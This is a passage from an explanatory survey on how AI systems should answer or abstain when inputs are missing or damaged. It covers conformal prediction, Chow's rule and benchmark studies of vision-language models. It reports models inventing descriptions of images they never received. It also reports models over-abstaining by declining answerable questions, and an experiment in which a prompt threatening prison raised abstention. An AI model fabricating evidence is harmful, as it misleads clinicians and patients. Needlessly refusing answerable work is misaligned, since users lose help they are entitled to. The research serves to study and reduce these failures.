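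If the clinic uses real gaps instead, it needs enough calibration cases for each mask. With fewer than nine, the rank formula for 90% coverage gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the prediction set has to include every answer. Moayedikia recommends about 100 cases per mask, which is feasible with two or three modalities but not with forty separate measurements. Several recent methods therefore borrow calibration cases from other masks, and each needs an assumption to justify doing so. These methods mainly predict numbers, such as length of stay, so their prediction sets are intervals.

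Kong, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new case, including in what is missing. They suggest, for example, ranking the cases by similarity and multiplying the weight by 0.99 at each step down, which keeps the total weight at or below 100 however many cases there are. The method doesn't assume a particular missingness mechanism, but its coverage guarantee weakens as the calibration cases behave more differently from the new case. The bound on this loss depends on distributions that are unknown in practice, so a hospital could not calculate its actual coverage.

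Fan and colleagues' method uses the known answers of the calibration cases to impute their missing inputs, then deletes whichever inputs the new case lacks. The resulting cases differ slightly from real cases with the same inputs missing, so the method weights each one by how common it is among those real cases relative to the imputed ones. The coverage guarantee then holds for any missingness mechanism, provided that the imputation can produce every kind of case that really occurs and the weights are correct. A second classifier estimates the weights, and its errors can reduce coverage below the target by as much as they distort the distribution. In a simulation with 100 inputs, the weighted version reached about 88% coverage instead of the target of 90%. A variant that keeps cases at random, with probabilities based on the same weights, reached 91%.

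In *Beyond Imputation*, Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026) train decision trees that accept missing values instead of imputing them, then learn a threshold that depends on the trees' outputs and the mask. One version guarantees coverage among all cases that lack a given input, whatever else they lack. Another guarantees it for each mask that occurs among the calibration cases. For the remaining masks, the guarantee is approximate and depends on how well the trees and the mask together can identify those cases.

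They tried the approximate version on hospital records, using 300 features to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. Across the 50 masks in the test data, coverage fell short of 90% by less than half a percentage point on average. The few masks with coverage under 85% had hardly occurred among the 1,000 calibration cases, so borrowing helps with rare masks but does not fully make up for the lack of calibration cases.

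None of these methods protects against a new cause of missing inputs, such as a server fault. Coverage under a mask can then fall by as much as the new cases differ from the calibration cases, according to a general bound that Moayedikia quotes.

### Coverage is not selective risk

Even when a system has a guarantee of 90% under every mask, more than one in ten of the answers it gives can be wrong.

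Suppose a fifth of the clinic's patients get a set with one diagnosis, and half of these diagnoses are wrong. The other patients get a set with both diagnoses, which always contains the correct one. Coverage is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100% = 90%. If the assistant answers when the set contains one diagnosis and abstains otherwise, its answer rate is 20% and its selective risk is 50%, no better than choosing between the two diagnoses at random.

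With two possible answers and no empty sets, every miss comes from a set with one answer, so

selective risk = (1 − coverage) / share of cases with a single answer

Holding coverage equal across masks therefore makes selective risk higher where an input is missing. At 90% coverage, if 80% of the patients with a scan get a single diagnosis, 12.5% of those diagnoses are wrong. If only 20% of the patients without a scan get one, half of those diagnoses are wrong. With correct posteriors, Chow's rule keeps selective risk at or below c under every mask.

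The humour results show that this is a practical problem. MCCF returned 1.72 answers per set on average, so if no set was empty, 28% of the cases had a single answer. Coverage was 90.2%, and the 9.8% of sets that missed the correct answer must all have been single-answer sets. About 35% of the single answers were therefore wrong, compared with 42% if the classifier had answered everything. A system that gave those single answers would have an expected loss of 0.35 on each, so at c = 0.2 it would do better to abstain on all of them.

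The assistant can also make the opposite mistake and abstain when it should answer. When the scan is missing, the set for the patient with the cough contains both diagnoses, but at c = 0.35 the assistant should still answer "no pneumonia", since that is 70% likely.

### From a set to a decision

To turn such prediction sets into a Chow decision, the clinic first has to supply the rejection cost, because the coverage target does not include it. A 90% target fixes how often the sets miss the true label, whether an abstention takes a minute of a nurse's time or leads to a night in hospital.

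The clinic also needs the chance that the answer is wrong, given the inputs that arrived and the mask. It can approximate this by sorting cases with known diagnoses by mask and measuring the error rate among the single-answer sets. If 6% are wrong with a scan and 35% without one, then at c = 0.2 the assistant should give its single answers when it has the scan and abstain when it does not. These cases must be separate from the ones that set the thresholds, and any missing scans must be missing for the usual reasons.

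This still treats all single answers under a mask alike, although some may have a 5% chance of error and others 40%. To follow Chow's rule case by case, the clinic would also have to group the cases by stated confidence, measure how often the assistant is right in each group, and let it answer only where that rate is at least 1 − c. Such groups soon become small. If 12 of 60 answers in a group are wrong, the measured error rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 32%, so at c = 0.2 the clinic cannot tell from this sample whether the assistant should answer.

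Once the clinic has reliable probabilities for each mask, it no longer needs the sets to decide whether to answer. After an abstention, the sets can still help the doctor who takes over by narrowing many possible diagnoses to, say, three.

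## What do vision-language models do when the image is absent or damaged?

The classifiers in the earlier experiments return a probability for every answer, which a clinic can compare with the threshold 1 − c. A vision-language model returns text instead. If a chest scan fails to upload, that text may include a note that the scan is missing, or it may describe a scan the model never received.

Asadi and colleagues measured how often models describe an image they never received. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions with no images, ten in each of twenty categories, including X-rays, skin lesions, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent each question without other instructions or any mention that an image was missing. They then used GPT-5 to classify every reply by whether it mentioned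 a missing image or showed any uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages.

The models were the leading ones of 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave mirages more than 60% of the time, averaged over the categories. The replies were often very specific. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

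Under this scoring, a reply that expresses doubt even once does not count as a mirage, but a general textbook answer without a caveat does, even if it describes no image.

Small changes to the prompt made mirages much more common. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The companies' own chat programs acknowledged a missing image more often than the same models did through programming interfaces, but only when that line was absent. A clinic's software could easily report an attachment that never arrives by counting it before the upload fails. The model would then receive a mask of (1, 1) when the true mask is (1, 0).

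The invented findings lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a brain MRI, a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a mole, 200 times each, without sending any of the images. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more frequent in total. Heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas, which all call for urgent action, were among the most common. The wording of the request may explain some of this. The researchers told the model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, and people who ask for a diagnosis of a mole often have a reason to worry about it.

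### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Models can also answer many picture questions correctly without the picture. Asadi and colleagues removed the images and videos from six standard benchmarks and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

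These ratios include answers that are right by chance. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 61.5% with them. It therefore kept 71% of its accuracy, but only 57% of its accuracy above the 20% expected from random guessing. On a yes-or-no benchmark, random guessing scores about 50%, which is at least half of any model's accuracy. Individual models also differ from the average. By the study's counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so it kept less than half of its accuracy.

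These results don't show whether the models would have declined to answer if allowed to, because the instructions for five of the benchmarks required exactly one answer and those for the sixth required a word or short phrase.

A correct answer without the image is not necessarily a fault. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, a model should answer if the text makes one answer at least 80% likely. The text of these benchmarks can be very informative. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had presumably learned the question writers' habits, which would not help with real patients. A posterior learned from such text can therefore be badly wrong in the clinic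 even if it is well calibrated on the benchmark.

The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers thirty academic subjects, the model did better without this notice in 23 subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two.

Extra input, including a correct mask, cannot make the best possible prediction worse, so GPT-5.1 must have used the text less effectively when the prompt included the notice. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, a cautious one for declared guesses and another that exploits hidden patterns in the questions. The notice may also have made the prompt less like the benchmark questions in the model's training data. Such familiarity seems to matter, since merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's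 accuracy. The comparison covers one model and one wording, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

To obtain a test that requires vision, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. It would have scored zero if it had ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, so the images corrected some of its wrong guesses, but not many. The filter also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models each guessed at random among five options, it would remove 49% of the questions.

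### What training leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues attribute mirages to how these models learn. In ordinary training, a model receives a question with its image and incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. They prove two results about this loss and add a supposition.

The first proof compares the best model that uses images with the best model that ignores them. The average loss is lowest when a model states the true posterior given its inputs. With question Q, image V and answer A, the lowest loss is therefore the entropy H(A | Q, V) for a model that uses the image and H(A | Q) for one that doesn't. The gap between them is

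H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. For patients like the one with the cough, the gap is 0.41 bits per case. For the earlier group with a 10% risk of pneumonia, whose scans are usually clear, it is only 0.11 bits. When questions largely give away their answers, training puts little pressure on a model to look at the picture.

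The second proof concerns questions with no image or the wrong image. If the training data contain no such cases, the training loss does not depend on how the model handles them. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one always declines to answer these questions and the other always makes up the image's contents.

That leaves open which of the two a real model will resemble. Here Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images its training data make likely, and that this comes to roughly the same as answering about the single likeliest one:

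p(answer | question, no image) = ∫ p(answer | question, image) p̂(image | question) d(image) ≈ p(answer | question, likeliest image)

Here p̂ is the probability of each image given the question, according to the training data. Neither the equality nor the approximation follows from the proofs, and the difference between them matters for Chow's rule. As with the patient with the cough, a model that averages over the plausible images can abstain when it would have answered using only the most likely image.

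A model that computes the correct average might still produce a mirage, because a written report has to describe a particular scan. The model could assign the right probability to its final answer and still invent the description above it.

The models' lean towards disease fits the supposition that they impute the missing image. Ahmed and colleagues point out that images tend to enter collections because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question is an abnormal one. But a model that only ever imputed would never flag a missing image, and the models in the Phantom-0 test sometimes did. Companies do not publish all their training data, which may well include conversations about forgotten attachments. The claim that training never covers missing images is therefore safer for a model trained only on complete examples than for a commercial assistant.

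The same argument applies to blank and swapped images. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on questions paired with a black image, a wrong image of the right kind, or a wrong image from another field. Before retraining, the models produced mirages in 45% to 88% of these cases. Training on such cases reduces the rate considerably but causes some false abstentions.

### Damaged exam pictures and hidden pages

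Madhusudhan and colleagues gave models damaged evidence and scored whether they declined to answer. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 1,137 answerable questions and 942 unanswerable ones. One part has science and engineering exam questions with pictures, and the other has questions about long documents. The researchers made questions unanswerable in 22 ways, such as covering at least 70% of a picture with black rectangles, blurring it heavily, hiding pages of a document, adding a note that contradicted the document, or rewriting the question to ask about something the picture could not show. Two other models had to agree that a question had become unanswerable, and human annotators confirmed 98% of a sample.

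The standard prompt did not mention abstaining. A second version added what amounts to a penalty clause, warning that any wrong answer could have extremely harmful effects and that the user would go to prison and pay a fine for mistakes. It also told the model to answer only if very confident and otherwise to say "I Don't Know". The table shows results for three 2025 models, first without the clause and then with it.

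| Model | Exams: answerable questions right | Exams: unanswerable questions declined | Documents: answerable questions right | Documents: unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% → 59.7% | 1.2% → 41.7% | 67.3% → 64.6% | 17.0% → 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% → 61.8% | 4.9% → 37.2% | 62.9% → 61.2% | 2.0% → 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 50.0% → 47.3% | 4.0% → 18.2% | 58.2% → 59.8% | 3.6% → 37.9% |

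In Chow's terms, the clause gave both models a good trade-off between errors and abstentions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained about 116 more times on the exam questions, made about 113 fewer errors and lost only three correct answers, which was worthwhile at almost any rejection cost. GPT-5 abstained about 111 more times, made some 91 fewer errors and lost 20 correct answers.

Even with the clause, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered far too many of the exam questions, and 59% of its answers were wrong. At c = 0.2, always abstaining would have given a loss of 0.2 per question, compared with about 0.5 for the model. Nearly half of the questions are unanswerable by design, which makes the exam much harsher than an ordinary clinic. But even on the answerable questions, 37% of the model's answers were wrong.

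The clause both threatens prison for an error and explicitly permits the model to say "I Don't Know", so the experiment can't show which change worked. It also doesn't state a penalty for abstaining, so a model can't use it to calculate Chow's threshold, 1 − c.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, which could in principle serve as the posterior in Chow's rule. This worked fairly well for documents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When every score of 4 or less counted as an abstention, the model declined 76.6% of the unanswerable questions and still answered 60.1% of the answerable ones correctly. The scores carried little information for exam pictures. The same cut-off led to abstention on 58.9% of the unanswerable questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 47.7%.

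Other measures of confidence did no better on the exam pictures. The researchers drew ten replies to each question and abstained if no answer won a majority, but this method separated answerable from unanswerable questions worse than chance. With Qwen's internal probabilities, the best cut-off they found abstained on every question.

On the exam questions, the most helpful prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out first which evidence was present and which was missing. With this prompt, the model declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right. It could evidently detect much of the damage, but did not show this under the standard prompt. On documents, the same prompt made the model too cautious. It declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones was only 46.4%.

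Adding a second copy of the model as a checker had a similar effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair declined up to 95% of the unanswerable document questions but answered fewer than half of the answerable ones correctly.

Madhusudhan and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone, scored 0.34, which leaves a gap of about 0.49. No experts took the test. Instead, the researchers extrapolated from published human scores on similar exams and assumed that experts would decline 98.5% of the unanswerable questions and never decline an answerable one. When they varied the assumed exam accuracy, the gap ranged only from 0.45 to 0.53, but they kept the assumptions about declining fixed. Experts who sometimes declined hard but answerable questions would score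 lower than estimated.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent and try to interpret it when it is damaged or contradictory. But when Asadi and colleagues removed the image, they mostly got confident descriptions. Comparing the prompts resolves most of this conflict.

The conclusion about absent evidence rests on a breakdown by type of damage for a single set-up, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to reason step by step and given the penalty clause. There, the model declined 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence the researchers had removed. The Phantom-0 questions came with no penalty clause and no mention of declining. Under its standard prompt, MM-AQA also found abstention rates of only 1% to 5% on the exam questions.

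The missing evidence was also easier to notice in the documents. A hidden page or a row of black bars leaves a visible gap, whereas a Phantom-0 question arrives as plain text, and only its wording implies that something is missing. Even in MM-AQA, the model often tried to answer despite visible damage. When the researchers cropped or masked an exam picture, it declined only 26.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any kind of damage. It declined 78.5% of the questions they had rewritten to ask for something impossible. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the difference to how obvious it is from the input that the question is unanswerable. The model is apparently more likely to attempt an answer when part of the picture remains.

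The difference in scoring has the opposite effect. MM-AQA counts a reply as an abstention if it contains a listed phrase, such as "I don't know". The Mirage study didn't count a reply as a failure if it showed any doubt. Applying MM-AQA's stricter test to Phantom-0 would probably have made the models look worse.

The two results are therefore consistent. In both studies, the 2025 models seldom declined to answer unless encouraged to. They declined more often when strongly encouraged, especially if the gap was easy to see. The Phantom-0 test is closer to a failed upload in a clinic, because a doctor who believes the scan has arrived will not warn the model about missing evidence.

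### Inputs that contradict each other

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) swapped inputs instead of removing them. Each test case in their benchmark, OMD-Bench, starts with a video, an audio clip and a written description of the same thing, such as a barking dog, and a question that requires recognising it. The researchers replaced one, two, all or none of the three inputs with material about something else, which gives eight patterns. They applied all eight to 255 questions, once with real recordings and once with generated ones, for 4,080 cases. Every question had five options, one of which was to abstain.

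The target is the behavior of human annotators, who almost never abstained when up to two inputs were swapped but abstained on about 98% of cases when all three were. None of the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, came close to this pattern. The table gives their abstention rates on the generated recordings when they answered directly.

| | Two inputs swapped | Three inputs swapped |
|---|---|---|
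| Human target | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.4% | 70.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 5.0% | 14.9% |

All four models abstained too often when two inputs were swapped and too rarely when three were. Abstaining with two inputs swapped is more defensible than it looks, though. If the video shows a cat, the recording is of thunder and the text describes a dog, a model can't tell from the inputs alone which one is the original. The annotators could usually choose an answer, presumably because only one of the three had a matching answer among the options. When two Qwen models were tested without options, their accuracy with two inputs swapped fell by more than 60 percentage points. In a clinic, where nobody supplies a list containing the right answer, three contradictory inputs could well justify abstaining.

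That reason does not justify the failure with three swapped inputs. Al Nazi and colleagues also found that the models relied mainly on text. The models averaged 79.6% accuracy when only the text was intact, 68.7% when only the video was, and 36.4% when only the sound was.

The models' stated probabilities would be of little use for Chow's rule. With two inputs swapped, Gemini 2.5 gave its chosen option an average probability of 98.5% but was right 70.5% of the time. At c = 0.2, a threshold of 80% would reject hardly any of its errors. The figures for three swapped inputs are harder to interpret, because the models often choose "abstain", and high confidence in that choice is not a mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised most models' confidence to nearly 100% under every pattern. It also cut Gemini 2.0's abstention rate with all three inputs swapped from 81.4% to 50.8%.

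Models may also answer from a different input than the one the question is about. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, replaced the sound of video clips with silence and asked which class best described the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 59.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 46.6%, evidently by using the picture. That inference is reasonable when the visible object makes the noise, but the answer still misdescribes the file, which contains no sound.

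### Models released in 2026

Fewer tests cover newer models, and none repeats Phantom-0. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs of the same scene and sent them to four open models without the photographs. Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 never refused. Gemma 4, released in 2026, refused all 300 questions on whether the two views were consistent and 293 of 300 on which objects were closest together, but only 21 of the 700 counting questions.

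All three tasks required a strict answer format, and Gemma 4 ignored it in two of them, so the format can't explain this pattern. The difference between tasks suggests that the model had learned to decline certain kinds of question and had no general check for a missing image. Ordinary scoring hides Gemma 4's better behaviour because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer. On the consistency questions without images, Gemma 4 scored 0%, while the other three models scored 50%, the same as random guessing.

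Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge whether they needed a missing input. Each model received one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and answered a question. It also stated whether the input was sufficient and what it would answer with the other one. When the researchers supplied the missing input in the film task, the answer changed in 70.1% of cases in the median setting. The median rate of predicted changes did not exceed 9.6% in any of the four tasks.

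Even a perfect forecaster would show part of this gap. For the patient with the cough, a scan would change the assistant's answer a quarter of the time, but a perfect assistant would still predict no change, because "no pneumonia" is the best single forecast. In the film task, each answer was a whole set of genres, so adding one genre also counted as a change. The models' separate statements about whether their input was sufficient are better evidence. Models seldom called their input insufficient, though they were often right when they did, and many answers changed after a model had called its input sufficient. A system that relied on these statements to decide when to ask for the missing input would ask too rarely.

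Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested the newest of these models, GPT-6 Luna, in October 2026 for *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* They used measurements of how much light a material lets through at each wavelength. They removed the section containing the lowest point, asked the model where the lowest point was, and offered "cannot be determined" as an option.

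When it reasoned briefly before answering, GPT-6 Luna chose that option for all 16 spectra given as tables in nanometres. It never chose it for the same spectra given as tables of photon energy, and it chose it between 0% and 19% of the time for plots. Through a separate interface built for quick decisions, it never chose the option in any format. The samples are small, but the difference between formats is too large to be due to chance.

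Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model was reacting to the missing answer or to any missing data, by comparing cuts that removed the answer with cuts that removed an irrelevant stretch. Given tables, GPT-6 Luna chose "cannot be determined" 55 percentage points more often when the cut removed the answer. Given plots, the difference was 16 points. The model answered 99% of the questions correctly from complete plots, so its failure to decline was not due to an inability to read them.

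The high mirage rates for entirely absent images thus come from 2025 models. In the 2026 results, whether a model noticed missing evidence still depended heavily on the task and format, and good accuracy on complete inputs did not guarantee that it would.

### Right answers with false evidence

Suppose a patient's scan fails to upload, and their notes put the risk of pneumonia at 10%. At c = 0.2, the assistant should answer "no pneumonia", which will be right for 90% of such patients. If it also says that the scan shows clear lungs, the loss under Chow's rule doesn't change, because the loss depends only on whether the answer is right.

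An invented report of a clear scan can lead a doctor to a worse decision. Suppose the doctor puts the risk of pneumonia at 10% after reading the notes, and the report lowers this estimate to 5%. Suppose also that a further test would catch every case and adds a loss of 0.07, on a scale where missing a case is a loss of 1. The test is worthwhile at 10% but not at 5%, so the doctor skips it. The risk given the notes is still 10%, so the expected loss rises from 0.07 to 0.10 per patient, even though the assistant's answer and its confidence were both correct given the notes.

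One remedy is to charge for false reports of evidence. Let p be the probability of the best answer, d the charge for claiming evidence the system never received, and e the small cost of adding a caveat that someone has to read. The expected losses are then:

- answering with an invented description: 1 − p + d
- answering and disclosing that the scan is missing: 1 − p + e
- abstaining: c

In this example, d would be 0.03, the extra loss from the doctor's skipped test. If d is larger than e, disclosure is better than invention, however likely the answer is. The charge alone is no reason to abstain. An assistant that can disclose should answer whenever p is at least 1 − c + e, which is close to the ordinary threshold.

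The assistant should abstain more often when its reply can't include a caveat. If the software accepts only "yes" or "no", and the doctor will take either as a reading of the scan, the penalty d applies to every answer. The assistant should then answer only if p is at least 1 − c + d, which is 83% here. It would still answer for this patient, where p is 90%, but not for one where p is 81%.

Ahmed and colleagues train their models to decline to answer whenever the image does not support the question, however good a guess might be. This rule requires no calibrated probability, and readers can rely on every description in a reply. But in this group, the model would abstain at a loss of 0.2, when an answer with a caveat has an expected loss of about 0.1.

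The right policy also depends on the question. "Does this patient have pneumonia?" has a true answer whether or not a scan exists, and the notes provide evidence about it. If the question is "What does this scan show?" and there is no scan, as in Phantom-0, every description is wrong, so Chow's rule already requires abstaining for any c below 1. If the scan exists but failed to upload, a guess such as "clear lungs" may be correct, but the assistant has not seen the scan, so the doctor should not count the guess as a second source of evidence.

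An assistant can disclose that a scan is missing only if it detects the absence, which the models in these studies often failed to do. The upload software can help by telling the model that no scan arrived and printing the same notice above the reply. But a similar notice lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy in the Mirage study, so a clinic would have to measure how often answers given with the notice are right before applying a threshold to them.

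## Can a model learn to decline without refusing what it could answer?

A clinic can try four ways to stop its assistant from describing scans it never received. The upload software can check that an image exists before passing on the question. A separate detector can test whether the image fits the question and block the model if it doesn't. The prompt can tell the model to abstain when evidence is missing, or developers can train the model to decline. Blocking every question would also prevent these false descriptions, so the clinic must also measure false abstention, which is how often the system declines when the image is valid and sufficient.

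### Checking that an image exists

A simple check can reject a message with no file, or an image whose pixels are all the same colour. It takes almost no compute and would hardly ever reject a real scan. Ahmed and colleagues did not test such a check, but their results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, produced mirages for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same field as the question and 23.7% of wrong images from another field. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate was 45.0%. Rejecting every black image would have cut this to 20.4% without any false abstentions.

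The check can't catch another patient's scan, so the case for the other remedies rests mainly on images that look normal.

### Telling the model to abstain

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eleven models on ordinary, unedited photographs. Half of the 300 questions asked about something the photograph did not show. To keep the wording from revealing which questions these were, the researchers had trained a small classifier on the text of the questions and discarded those it could sort without the picture.

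When given only a question, the eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average and the three closed models 16.3%. When asked instead whether the question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. But the open models also rejected 23% of the answerable questions, and the closed models 32%. A clinic that used this prompt as a first step would prevent many mirages but cause many false abstentions.

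The models evidently had information they did not use when answering. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen found a pattern of internal activity that ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 90% of the time, even when the model was prompted only to answer. Their training method, Rep2Act, makes the model first write one letter for "answerable" or "unanswerable". It raised the share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 59.3% to 88.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Always answering would score 50%.

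Ahmed and colleagues found the same trade-off with invalid images. On a 500-question development set, an instruction to abstain cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 7.0% but raised false abstention from 1.6% to 38.0%. Making the model first state whether the image supported the question cut the mirage rate to 0.8% but raised false abstention to 71.4%.

Instructions to abstain seem to work best on familiar subjects. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, report near-perfect robustness in several tests with natural images once the prompt told models to abstain when uncertain. The same approach failed for classifying the shapes of galaxies, where the models lacked the knowledge to recognise their own uncertainty. *CLIP-UP*, a paper on detecting unanswerable picture questions, notes that some benchmark prompts name the kind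 of problem to look for, which a clinic could not do because it does not know in advance whether the next scan will be missing or misfiled.

### Training on invalid images

Ahmed and colleagues' training method, TIDE, has a matching stage and a declining stage.

In the matching stage, the program takes a question and five candidate images: the right one, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from another field, and two that belong to other questions. It computes a similarity s between the question and each image, and adjusts the model to reduce

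loss = −log [exp(s₀/0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ/0.2)]

where s₀ is the similarity of the right image and the sum runs over all five. If the model can't tell the images apart, the right one gets a share of one fifth and the loss is log 5. The loss falls as that share grows. This stage changes only the projector, the part that converts image features into a form the language model can use, and it never uses the answers.

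In the declining stage, each of 3,000 training questions appears four times, with the right image, a black image, and two kinds of wrong image. The model is trained to give the correct answer when it has the right image, and otherwise to decline in a sentence that gives the reason. The training adjusts a small set of weights added to the language model and counts all four cases equally.

The theory gives the matching stage less support than it appears to. Ahmed and colleagues prove that adding a contrast between images to the ordinary loss rules out a model that ignores the image. But the proof concerns a contrast between answer probabilities, and training with that version left the mirage rate near its original level. The similarity version, used alone, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. Nearly all the benefit seems to come from the declining stage. In one training run,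 that stage alone gave 6.1% mirages and 22.2% false abstention on the development set, while both stages together gave 6.0% and 29.2%.

The main test used 1,000 new questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, scanned documents and video frames. Each question appeared once with its correct image and once with each of the three kinds of invalid image, for 4,000 cases. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models, three of them more than once from different random starting points (seeds), for a total of 15 configurations. After training, mirage rates fell in all 15, from 45–88% to 2.9–18.1%. The table shows the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

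| | Mirages: black image | Mirages: wrong image, same field | Mirages: wrong image, other field | False abstention | Right answers on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% | 37.5% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Seed 0 | 1.1% | 35.4% | 6.7% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Seed 1 | 0.0% | 15.5% | 0.9% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Seed 2 | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Seed 3 | 0.3% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |
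| Average after training | 0.4% | 24.4% | 3.5% | 14.8% | 49.1% |

Training almost eliminated mirages on black images, which a simple check would also have caught. It helped much less with wrong images from the same field, the case closest to a misfiled scan. The run with the fewest false abstentions hardly improved on these images.

All four runs used the same recipe, but false abstention on valid images ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. It was highest in the two runs with the fewest mirages. InternVL3-8B varied even more. In its second run, mirages fell to 2.9%. On valid images, however, the model declined 44.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

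### Adjusting how readily the model declines

The mix of training images may explain some of the false abstentions. Three quarters of the images in the declining stage are invalid, so the odds that an image is invalid are 3 to 1. If one image in twenty is invalid in the clinic, the odds there are 1 to 19, which is 57 times lower. A model that had learned perfect posteriors from the training mix would therefore decline too often in the clinic. By Bayes' rule, subtracting log 57 (about 4) from its log-odds of declining would correct this.

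The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Ahmed and colleagues doubled the proportion of valid images, false abstention fell from 22.2% to 15.0%. But it fell further, to 8.4%, when they doubled the proportion of wrong images instead. They ran each experiment once, so variation between runs could account for both results.

An adjustment of this kind works after training. The model's refusals all begin with the same token, so Ahmed and colleagues added a constant to that token's score at the start of each reply. For seed 2, a negative constant cut false abstention on the development set from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. With a separate constant for each run, seeds 0 and 2 had similar mirage rates at the same level of false abstention. Most of the difference between the two runs was therefore in how readily they declined, which a clinic can correct without retraining.

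### Which training examples matter

To find out which examples were responsible, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the declining stage with different sets of examples. The table gives results on the development set.

| Training examples | Mirages on invalid images | False abstention | Right answers on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
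| Valid and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Valid images and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| All four kinds, wrong images picked at random | 5.8% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on valid images more than doubled the mirage rate, so a clinic that adapts a model to its own scans could make the problem worse without noticing. Adding black images to the training data stopped mirages only on black images, and the model still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images.

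In the last row, the model was trained to decline with the same sentence, but on valid images paired with unanswerable questions. It still produced mirages for 77.3% of invalid images, so general training in refusal is not enough, and the training data has to include invalid images. The wrong images needn't be carefully chosen, since random ones worked about as well.

### How far to trust the results

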